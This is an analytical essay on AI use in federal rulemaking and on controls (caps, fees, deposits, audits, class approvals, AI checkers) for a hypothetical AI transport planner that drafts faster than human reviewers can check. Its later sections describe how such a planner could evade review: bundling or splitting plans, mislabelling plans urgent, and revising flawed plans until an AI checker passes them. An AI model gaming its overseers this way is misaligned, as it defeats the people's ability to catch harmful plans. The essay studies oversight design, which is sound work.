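Aida argues in *Ticking the Boxes* that notice-and-comment relies on written text as a proxy for thought. Congress designed the procedure when only a person could answer a comment, and a person has to understand a serious objection to answer it. An official may discover a gap in the agency's reasoning while trying to explain it.

An agency that used AI throughout the rulemaking process could publish longer notices and reply to more comments individually than ever. The public would probably take this as a sign of care, though perhaps nobody there had read even the best comments in full. Employers on Freelancer.com faced a similar problem when a well-tailored proposal no longer indicated a careful worker.

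Critics of the existing procedure reply that officials often make up their minds before the comments arrive, because they have spent years on a proposal and don't want to abandon it. Aida accepts that this may happen but thinks AI could make it worse. A junior official told to rebut every objection may develop doubts while writing the rebuttals, whereas a language model told to "rebut and reject all critical comments" will probably comply.

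The evidence for this benefit of writing is mixed. In Chen and Libgober's experiment, attempting a cost-benefit analysis reduced partisan bias, but giving reasons hardly did. This suggests that an agency loses more when AI does the analysis than when AI writes up a decision that officials have already thought through. AI may also reduce the stubbornness that critics describe, since an official has less reason to defend a draft that took 20 minutes to write.

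Aida also warns those who want a lighter procedure that if AI makes the old requirements easy to meet, Congress will feel less pressure to change them. Agencies could then go through the same steps indefinitely while learning even less from them.

### Minimum legal standards

Courts already require an agency that relies on a mathematical model to explain its assumptions and defend its methods. Ascher and Lewis, who work at the policy group Governing for Impact, argue that the same should apply to a language model, so the agency would have to explain why it chose the model, how it prompted it and how it checked the results.

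Ascher and Lewis also argue that the agency itself must deliberate. The Administrative Procedure Act allows an agency to issue a rule only after considering the material before it. They say DOGE allotted 12 minutes of human review to an AI-generated proposal, and they doubt that would be enough. They cite an appeals court's warning that an official who relies on badly skewed staff summaries of comments may fail in this duty. A skewed AI summary could raise the same problem.

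Their argument about prejudgment is more speculative. A court can disqualify an official whose mind is "unalterably closed", but as far as they know, no challenger has ever proved this. They suggest AI might change the analysis, because a prompt can rule out any change of position in advance. A court might answer that the relevant mind is that of the official who signs the rule, who remains free to reject the draft.

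Ascher and Lewis call their analysis provisional and acknowledge that agencies may never use AI so carelessly. DOGE's former general counsel has written that agencies still need lawyers and policy experts to do substantial work after using the tools. EPA likewise plans to have AI sort comments under human supervision.

These standards would be hard to enforce without records. Aida proposes that agencies disclose when they use AI to comply with the procedure, and perhaps which models and prompts they used. In Notice & Comment's *FAR from the APA*, James Goodwin and Arvind Salem add that an agency may not know how its model was trained. The government usually buys AI as an ordinary commercial product, on terms that don't require the seller to disclose this. Goodwin and Salem recommend negotiated contracts instead, and accept that these would slow purchases.

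### Relief for overburdened agencies

Supporters think the same tools could help agencies do work they have long neglected. In *AI-Empowered Regulatory Reform*, Bull describes a Virginia programme he directed that used AI to find costly or overlapping regulations and compare them with other states' rules. The software could produce a very rough cost-benefit analysis in about 20 seconds and a fuller one in 15 to 20 minutes. At the federal level, fewer than 2 per cent of regulations are significant enough to require a detailed analysis, and nobody has to check later whether that analysis was right.

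This use of AI fits the more hopeful part of Stephenson's model, in which easier research leads to better-informed decisions. Bull doesn't measure how much AI improved the decisions. Virginia says it has streamlined more than 35 per cent of its regulatory requirements, but it had already streamlined more than 25 per cent before the AI programme began.

Bull also reports that reviewing AI material is far quicker than writing from scratch. That helps an agency with a fixed number of rules to write. But if a review takes a fifth as long as writing and the number of drafts rises tenfold, staff will need twice as many hours.

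AI can save time for reviewers as well as drafters. Graham (2026), in *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says*, reports that an official at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission said AI was taking months off the agency's licensing reviews. The commission would have to check what the faster reviews miss to know whether they are as good as before.

Comment analysis is probably the supporters' strongest case. At a panel covered by Government Executive, the legal scholar Cary Coglianese said that contractors used to photocopy comments, cut them up and sort the pieces by hand. Aida's picture of officials thinking hard about each comment is therefore a rather generous description of the older practice. Software that takes over the contractors' sorting does not change the officials' work.

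Ascher (2026), in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, takes a middle position. He argues that human review capacity should limit how much AI an agency uses, and that an agency should avoid AI where checking the result takes as much effort as doing the work. A lawyer can check whether a rule is consistent with one court case, but would struggle to check a claim that it is consistent with all court cases.

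Ascher is unsure where comment summaries belong. An agency could test a tool on comments it has already analysed by hand, or check whether the tool's summary of a new set includes a sample of comments that staff independently judged significant. Either check would take much less time than rereading every comment, but neither would guarantee that the tool had found the one comment that mattered in a particular case.

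### Comment counts that meant nothing

Agencies have more comments to read than they used to. Marcum and Paine (2026), in *How Many Comments is a Lot?*, found that published comments on rulemakings averaged about 279,000 a year from 2008 to 2015 and 1.52 million a year from 2016 to 2025. A small number of proposals attract most of them. Marcum and Paine, who both had to answer public comments as federal officials, observe that very high totals can hide the few comments with useful information. The Administrative Procedure Act doesn't require agencies to consider how many comments they receive.

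For part of 2026, the comment totals on regulations.gov, the government's main comment website, were unreliable. Anyone who attached a file to a comment could say how many people it represented, up to 999,999, and the site added that number to the public count. In *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, Marcum and Haddad (2026) describe testing this on a land management proposal, whose count rose from 310 to over a million by the next day.

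Journalists had reported 500,000 comments on a proposal about federal grants, but the site has posted only about 165,000. An FAA maintenance order for one Airbus model shows 656,575 comments received and four posted. Marcum and Haddad can't prove that someone inflated that figure, but they can think of no other explanation. The government removed the question from the form on 4 September 2026 but did not correct the old totals.

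A gap between the number of comments received and the number posted can also have an innocent explanation. EPA posts a single copy of a letter it has received thousands of times, and some agencies are slow to post. HUD had received 1,109 comments on a fair-housing proposal when the comment period closed in February 2026, according to the National Fair Housing Alliance (2026), and by May it had published only 607. In a random sample of 300 proposals, Marcum and Haddad found that the two numbers usually matched closely.

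AI can write comments as easily as it can sort them, so the number of comments will become a less and less reliable measure of how many people care. A tool that reports the share of supporters and opponents therefore measures something that is easy to fake and that the law doesn't require the agency to weigh. If a mechanic explains why a maintenance order would damage an engine, the FAA needs that information whether four people commented or 656,575.

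## Designing controls for a planner faster than its reviewers

A control meant to restrain an AI planner has to burden the planner, whereas DOGE put the burden of SweetREX on the staff who checked its recommendations.

The transport committee can compare its options by how much work one more plan creates for the AI system and for the reviewers. The system drafts 400 plans a day at $2 each, while the four reviewers have a combined 24 working hours a day, enough for eight full reviews.

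| Control | What one more plan costs the planner | What it costs the reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| A 60-day wait alone | $2 and a delay | Three hours, or less care for every other plan |
| A cap on pending plans | A place that another plan could have used | Nothing once the cap is full |
| A size limit | An extra filing for each part | Less time per plan, but more plans |
| A fee or deposit at filing | The fee, or the risk of losing the deposit | Three hours, but fewer plans arrive |
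| A clock that starts on opening | $2 and a place at the end of a queue | Nothing until somebody opens the plan |
| Refusal on expiry | $2, usually for nothing | Nothing if they leave it unread |
| Random audits with penalties | A small chance of a large penalty | Three hours for one plan in 50 |
| Approval of a whole class | $2 | Nothing, once they have defined the class |
| AI-assisted review | $2 | A few minutes or less |

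### A cap on pending plans

If the committee caps pending plans at 480 and keeps the 60-day wait, the AI system can file an average of eight a day, which is as many as the reviewers can examine in full. It can still draft 400 a day, but it can file only 2 per cent of them.

Each plan the system files now takes a place that another plan could have used. When drafting cost $4,000, the human staff found five plans a day worth filing. If the system finds the same opportunities and values them as the staff did, its ninth-best plan of the day, the first one the cap excludes, is probably worth somewhat less than $4,000. Wasting a place costs the system that much, so the cap restores a good part of the old price of filing. The committee can set the cap knowing only how fast its reviewers work, without collecting money or estimating what the plans are worth.

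The committee also has to decide when a place becomes free again. If places become free after 60 days whether or not the committee has decided, the system will keep filing eight plans a day even when two reviewers are ill, and half of its plans will reach their deadline unread. If a place becomes free only when the committee decides on a plan, filing slows to four a day without anyone intervening. Tying places to decisions is safer, but it allows a hostile committee to shut the system down by deciding nothing.

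The system chooses its eight plans by how much they shorten the average journey, and a plan may rank highly because of its flaw. Cutting a remote estate's only bus saves time for everybody further along the route, and overestimating how far elderly passengers will walk makes a plan look better than it is. If flaws were spread evenly over the 400 drafts, the reviewers would miss a flawed plan about once every 50 days. If half of the eight are flawed, they will miss one every five days.

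Scientific bodies have started to use caps for similar reasons. The American Journal of Political Science's *New AJPS Submission Cap Policy* (2026) limits each person to three submissions in any 12 months, including co-written ones, with one waiver a year for a fourth. Submissions had risen by 19 per cent in a year, and one scholar had sent six papers in four months. The editors expect to lose very few good papers, because they know of nobody in recent years who published more than three articles in the journal within 12 months. They also hope that prolific authors will judge their own work more realistically before submitting it.

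The committee could likewise argue that a limit of eight plans a day would have covered everything its staff used to send. That assumes the number of good plans has not grown, but finding more of them is a large part of the case for using an AI system. The journal's cap is only a month old, so it is too early to know whether it has made reviewers read more carefully.

Caps differ in the period they cover and the people they count. The US National Institutes of Health allow each lead researcher six grant applications per calendar year, according to Ohio State University's *NIH policy update*. A researcher could therefore send six in December and six more in January, which the journal's rolling 12-month period would prevent. The journal also forbids duplicate profiles and counts each paper towards every co-author's cap, while arXiv counts it only towards the submitter's.

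An AI system can file under as many names as its operator registers, so the committee would have to apply the cap to the company or department responsible for the plans. It would also have to divide one total among all those companies and departments. If 50 bus companies each had their own 480 places, the committee would again receive 400 plans a day.

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's main public research funder, sometimes caps the number of applications from each university. Salmon (2026), in *the challenges of grant assessment reform*, cites a review that identified two risks of these caps: universities have to select applications themselves, and they may do it worse because they have less practice. Selecting takes an AI planner almost no effort, so only the risk of poor selection applies to it.

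Salmon also describes a UKRI fellowship scheme that may start limiting applications if it receives more than it can assess. If the transport committee announced a limit only after it had received too many submissions, whoever filed first would benefit, usually the AI system.

### Bigger plans and smaller ones

A cap on the number of plans encourages the planner to make each one bigger. If each of its eight daily plans contained 50 route changes, the planner would be back to 400 changes a day.

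Bundling also helps bad changes get approved. Suppose 49 of the changes each bring the city one unit of benefit, and the last, which cuts off an estate, does 20 units of harm. A committee that can only accept or reject the whole plan should accept it, because the city gains 29 units overall. The committee could insist on being able to remove parts, but the system may have written a timetable in which every part depends on the others.

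UKRI is moving towards larger awards to reduce the burden on applicants. Salmon points out that fewer, larger grants mean fewer reviews, but more depends on each one. Hetan Shah, who runs the British Academy, said at an event in November 2026 that "bigger isn't always better" in the humanities and social sciences.

A limit on the size of a plan can discourage bundling. Without a cap, though, it encourages the planner to split its plans, for example by presenting the closure of a railway line as 30 small timetable changes. If the committee uses both controls, the 30 pieces take up nearly four days' worth of places, leaving the planner fewer for its other plans.

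Some good plans work only as a whole. Running a bus later doesn't help passengers if the train it meets still leaves at the old time. The committee could allow for this by counting each route a plan changes as one place. A plan that changes ten routes would then use ten places, and the system would gain nothing by bundling changes together or splitting them up.

Any such measure can miss what makes a plan difficult to review. Naito's score counts pages, claims and references, so a one-line change to the fare formula would score low even though it could affect every passenger in the city. The number of passengers affected would be a better measure, but the AI system would supply the forecast of that number, so the reviewers would have to check it against ticket records.

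### Fees and deposits

A fee restrains an AI planner only if paying it uses up something the planner's objective includes. A $500 fee makes no difference to a planner whose objective includes only passenger minutes, although the company that runs it may notice the bill and tell it to file less. The committee could take the fee from the bus operating budget, so that each filing makes the planner do worse on passenger minutes.

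Schankerman and Schuett (2020), in *Patent Screening, Innovation, and Welfare*, worked out when such a fee should fall due. In their model, a bad patent covers an invention that its owner would have developed anyway, so the public bears the cost of a monopoly and gets nothing extra in return. The owner knows whether the invention is of this kind, and the patent office finds out with probability e. If a patent is worth V to its owner, the fee for applying is F and the fee on approval is G, a bad application is worth filing when

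(1 − e)(V − G) > F.

Good applications always pass in this model, so their owners pay F + G however the office divides the total. Owners of bad applications prefer to pay on approval, because they avoid that payment if the office rejects their applications.

For example, suppose a bus plan is worth $10,000 to the planner, the reviewers catch 95 per cent of flawed plans and the fees total $1,000. If the planner pays on filing, a flawed plan costs $1,000 and brings in $500 on average, so the planner will not file it. If it pays only on approval, a flawed plan costs nothing to file and brings in $450 on average after fees.

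The fee also has to be combined with a real review. If reviewers skim every plan and catch only 6 per cent of the flaws, a flawed plan brings in $9,400 on average. A fee high enough to deter it would also deter every good plan worth less than $9,400. Schankerman and Schuett proved that, for patents too small to be worth a lawsuit, fees can keep out bad applications and let through good ones of the same value only if the office charges something at filing and examines what it receives. An earlier version of their paper, *Screening for Patent Quality*, describes examination and early fees as complementary.

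Schankerman and Schuett also fitted the model to American data. They estimate that 60 per cent of applications are bad and that the patent office stops 48 per cent of those, so 44 per cent of patents are bad. They inferred these figures from grant rates and lawsuits, and the figures depend on the model. In the simulation, charging the same fees earlier makes little difference by itself. But if the office spends the extra revenue on examination, it stops 55 per cent of bad applications, and social welfare rises by 0.8 per cent.

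There is some direct evidence that fees deter weak applications. *Are patent fees effective at weeding out low-quality patents?* (de Rassenfosse and Jaffe, 2017) studied a 1982 American law that raised patent fees. The cost of keeping a patent to full term rose from $239 to $3,200, according to the blog Written Description (2015). The increase removed about 10 per cent of the patents in the lowest-quality tenth, or roughly one in a hundred of all patents.

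That is a modest effect for a 13-fold increase. It was concentrated in firms with more than 20 patents, which is encouraging because an AI planner also files in bulk. But de Rassenfosse and Jaffe measured quality with indicators such as citations and renewals, which reflect a patent's economic importance but are weak evidence of whether it harms anyone.

The committee could also ask for a deposit and return it unless a review finds a flaw. With reviewers who catch 95 per cent of flaws, any deposit above about $526 would make the flawed $10,000 plan not worth filing, and a good plan would cost nothing in the end. With reviewers who catch 6 per cent, the deposit would have to exceed about $157,000.

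A deposit also makes delay effective again, because a longer wait restrains an AI planner if each pending plan ties up something scarce. If each plan needs a $600 deposit and the planner has $288,000 to lodge, it can keep 480 plans pending, the same number as under the cap. Doubling the wait ties up each deposit for twice as long, which halves the number of plans the planner can file in a given period.

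Fees and deposits separate good plans from bad ones only if the planner can tell them apart. Small payments were informative in the online job experiments because applicants knew something about their own abilities. An AI system that has misjudged how far people will walk will pay as readily for its flawed plan as for a sound one.

### When the clock starts and what happens when it stops

A waiting period that starts when a plan is filed can end before anyone reads the plan. The committee could instead start the 60 days when a reviewer opens the plan. If the reviewers open eight plans a day, at most eight a day can finish the wait. The other 392 stay in a queue, so the overload delays the planner's plans without reducing the time for each review. Antitrust officials lacked this protection in 2021 because the waiting period for mergers started at filing.

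A delay that starts when someone opens a plan is easy to get around, because a reviewer under pressure can click on 400 files in a morning and software can do it in a second. The delay should start only when a named reviewer takes on the plan, and no reviewer should be able to take on more than two plans a day.

With that rule in place, the reviewer needs just three hours of the 60 days. The committee can set the length of the remaining delay based only on how long residents need to object and how long facts take to emerge.

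The queue would keep growing, though, and most of the plans in it would be out of date before anyone reached them. Combining the clock with a cap on pending plans keeps the queue short. The committee could also let the system replace a stale plan with a fresh one without losing its place in the queue.

If the clock starts at filing, the committee needs to refuse plans by default when time runs out, so that unread plans don't take effect. Schankerman and Schuett simulated approval by default with a patent office that grants every application unexamined and leaves mistakes to courts that never err. Welfare was 5.2 per cent lower than under the present American system, and lower than with no patents at all.

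The courts could not repair the damage because few bad patents would reach them. In the simulation of the present system, only 17 per cent of bad patents are valuable enough for a rival to consider a lawsuit. The owners of about two-thirds of these patents avoid a lawsuit by offering the rival a cheap licence, which leaves about 6 per cent of all bad patents open to challenge. McNollgast's fire alarms also miss small harms, because small harms are not worth contesting.

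Refusing plans that lapse unread means the planner gains nothing by filing more than eight a day. To stop it from refiling lapsed plans, the committee would have to count refilings against the cap or bar them for a year. Publishing a list of the plans that lapsed unread would reveal whether the committee was blocking plans by ignoring them, and would show the city how useful a fifth reviewer would be.

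Urgent plans need an exception to the delay, and a planner that benefits from the exception will label many of its plans urgent. The committee could let an urgent plan, such as a repair to an unsafe junction, take effect immediately but lapse after 30 days unless a reviewer approves it. Each urgent plan would count toward the cap, so the planner would have to leave room for real emergencies.

### Random audits

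The committee could also let most plans take effect, choose eight a day at random for a full review, and penalise the planner for each flaw the reviewers find. The reviewers would then have a 1.9 per cent chance of catching any particular flawed plan. If that plan is worth $4,000 to the planner, a penalty above about $207,000 would make it not worth filing.

A larger penalty also gives the planner a reason to look for flaws it does not know about, including harm that its objective leaves out. If one plan in 20 is flawed and the penalty is $400,000, knowing before filing whether a plan is flawed is worth about $180 per plan.

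Choosing plans at random also keeps the planner from influencing which ones are reviewed. In 60 days, the reviewers would examine 480 plans and find about 23 with flaws. They could then estimate the share of flawed plans to within about two percentage points, a check missing at the software company that doubled its output.

If the penalty fails to deter, though, nearly all of the 20 flawed plans a day will take effect. Kolt (2026) warns in *Governing AI Agents* that incentives, monitoring and enforcement may not work on AI agents whose decisions nobody can interpret and that operate at unprecedented speed and scale. A fine has to be imposed on an operator who can pay it and change what the system does. Kolt argues for new technical and legal infrastructure to make agents visible and assign liability.

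Besides imposing fines, the city could lower the planner's cap by 50 plans for the next two months for each flaw the reviewers find. This would affect even a system that puts no value on money, because it could file fewer of its own plans. Audits still suit only plans that the city can reverse cheaply, because no penalty can get a patient to hospital on a route that has already closed.

### Approving a class of actions

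The committee could approve a class of plans in advance instead of reviewing each one. For example, it could let the system move any bus by up to five minutes, provided that no stop loses a service and no passenger misses a timed connection. A simple program can check both conditions. If 300 of the 400 daily plans fit the class, and the committee spends 60 hours defining and testing it, the committee gives up 20 full reviews but from then on has 900 fewer hours of review work each day.

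Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, finds a model for such controls in administrative law, the law that controls government agencies. Caputo argues that people who delegate decisions to AI face the same problems as a legislature that delegates to an agency, and can borrow some of the same rules.

American law requires Congress to give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and to be very explicit when it delegates a question of major importance. Caputo applies these requirements to the governance of AI itself. With clear enough guidance, an AI system could work out how capable a new model must be before its developer has to test it for serious dangers, and an accountable person could accept or reject that threshold. It could also decide how to divide a company's red-teaming effort, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, as long as people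 approve very large shifts.

The limits of a class need careful drafting. A system allowed to move a bus by five minutes each day can move it by an hour in 12 days, so the committee should measure the five minutes from the last timetable it reviewed.

Approving a goal is riskier than approving a class of actions. Kolt discusses a user who tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The instruction doesn't specify which methods are acceptable or when the agent should come back for permission. The goal "shorten average journeys" doesn't either, so a planner could meet it by cutting off the remote estates.

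Within an approved class, the planner can file plans with little effort, so control depends on where the limits are and whether somebody enforces them. When an agency claims power over a major question, a court can decide whether Congress granted it. The committee has no similar body to decide whether a plan is within the limits, and it has already decided not to read these plans itself. It can use the program to check conditions that a program can measure and random audits to check the rest.

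Caputo calls the analysis preliminary and accepts that administrative law often does not fit the problems of AI governance. The evidence that procedure keeps human agencies faithful to their instructions is also weak, which is another reason for caution.

### Explaining a plan and justifying it

Caputo also argues that procedure can partly make up for a lack of understanding. A court may be unable to judge whether an emission limit is right, but it can check whether the agency gave reasons, considered all the evidence and listened to the people affected. The reasons must be the agency's true ones, not a plausible justification that its lawyers thought of afterwards.

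AI systems could give reasons too, and Caputo thinks people might be able to check those reasons better than they can check an official's. Researchers can study the computations inside a model or monitor the reasoning it writes out before answering. Caputo also wants AI systems that make governance decisions to take comments from the public and respond to them.

The difficulty is that a planner can now give reasons with little work. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) asks whether it is legal or moral for AI to make justifications so easy for officials, and whether thinking is a duty officials may not delegate.

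The economist James Broughel (2026) pressed this point in *A Busier Government, Not a Better One*, a reply to Caputo's essay, which argued that AI could make bureaucracy easier to scrutinise. Broughel replied that the reasoning an agency displays may not be the reasoning it used. In his view, the public process is largely a formality, and officials mostly settle matters elsewhere. AI would improve the agency's output without changing its incentives, so the public would get better-looking justifications for the same decisions.

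Broughel expects public comments to suffer too, because a detailed comment will no longer show that the writer has something at stake and something worth saying. He compares what may follow to George Akerlof's model of the used-car market, in which buyers who cannot tell good cars from bad offer a middling price for all of them, and the owners of good cars stop selling. If agencies start to discount every comment, well-informed people will stop writing them.

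Mass-produced comments predate today's AI. Broughel cites a New York attorney general's investigation that found nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on a 2017 internet rule were fake. He also cites a GAO survey of 52 federal programme offices, almost all of which reported that comments had led to at least some substantive changes in their rules. The survey relies on the agencies' own accounts, but its results do not fit well with the idea that the process is mostly a formality.

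In a note published with the article, Caputo agrees that agencies need the right incentives and that legal reforms are probably necessary. He replies that Congress, the courts and the public could use advanced AI to examine agencies' decisions directly, which might create those incentives. Whether it does depends largely on what information the overseers have. If they have only the published justification, they can use AI to find contradictions and missing evidence, but not to discover that the agency's real reason was different.

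The transport committee has an advantage over a judge reviewing an official's decision, because it can run its planner again with different facts. Suppose the AI system proposes to cut a route and gives as its reason that only 30 people a day use it. The committee can change the figure to 300 and repeat the run. If the system still cuts the route, the low number of passengers did not decide the matter. The test costs $2 and takes a little of a reviewer's time. It works only if the system behaves the same way in a rerun as in ordinary use.

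### Letting AI do the reviewing

AI-assisted review is the only control in the table that increases the number of plans the committee can examine, and it puts very little burden on the planner. Suppose an AI checker reads all 400 plans, the committee refuses those it flags, and it catches 90 per cent of the flawed ones. Two flawed plans a day would still get through. To match the old record of one missed flaw every 80 days, the checker could miss at most one flaw in 1,600.

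The planner can also keep revising a flawed plan until a version gets past the checker. If each version has a one-in-ten chance, the planner needs ten attempts on average, which cost it $20. Counting every attempt against the pending cap would make retrying much more expensive.

The calculation assumes that the checker's mistakes are independent of the planner's. If both systems make the same wrong assumption about how far elderly people will walk, the checker will pass every version of a plan based on it. Human reviewers could look for shared errors by reading eight randomly chosen plans from those the checker passes each day. With two flawed plans among about 380, they would find one roughly every 25 days, so it would take them months to learn what kind of mistake the two systems share.

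The public may not accept such a checker, however accurate it is. CRANE, a UKRI-funded research network, used AI to reject half of the proposals for cybersecurity research before a person had read them, according to Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026). Ten days after that report, following a backlash from academics, CRANE promised to review all the applications again, according to the same publication's *Grant proposals rejected by 'AI triage' to be reassessed* (2026). CRANE now has to do the reading that the tool was supposed to save, though the reversal does not show that the AI chose badly.

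### Useful plans that never arrive

A pending cap and refusal on expiry both keep plans out, and most of those plans are good. If 95 per cent of the AI system's 400 daily drafts are sound, a cap of eight a day leaves about 372 good plans unsent. If the committee instead skimmed all 400 and let them take effect unless it found a flaw, the city would get those 372 plans along with about 19 flawed ones. If all good plans are equally valuable, the cap is better only when a flawed plan does at least 20 times as much harm as a good one does good.

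The true ratio is probably lower, because the system sends the plans it values most and holds back those worth less than average. Schankerman and Schuett found that a sizeable loss can be worth accepting. In their simulation, the best policy raises patent fees to about five times their present level. Worthwhile inventions fall by 7 per cent, but overall welfare rises by 3 per cent because the public bears less of the cost of bad patents.

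The committee can recover many of the lost plans by treating small changes differently from large ones. Suppose it approves five-minute changes as a class and spends six hours a day auditing two of the 300 that take effect. If such a change is worth $50 to the planner, a penalty of about $8,000 is enough to deter a flawed one. The other 18 hours allow six full reviews a day, so the committee would set the cap at 360. The remaining 100 drafts a day compete for those six reviews.

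Some good plans would still lose every time. Trattner and LaRosa (2026), in *AI exposes what grant review really measures*, describe a researcher who wants to study how AI-driven news systems serve speakers of a small language. There is no dataset and no agreed measure of success. A rival who proposes to study an English-language system has data and early results, so a panel can reasonably call that project more feasible. If panels keep deciding this way, the lack of past research on the small language will keep it poorly studied.

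A remote estate with two buses a day produces few ticket records, so the AI system has little evidence that a third bus would save anyone time and will rarely rank that plan among its best six. The committee could reserve one of its six full reviews each day for a plan that residents propose, and pay somebody to count people at the stop. That would leave five full reviews a day for the system's own plans.
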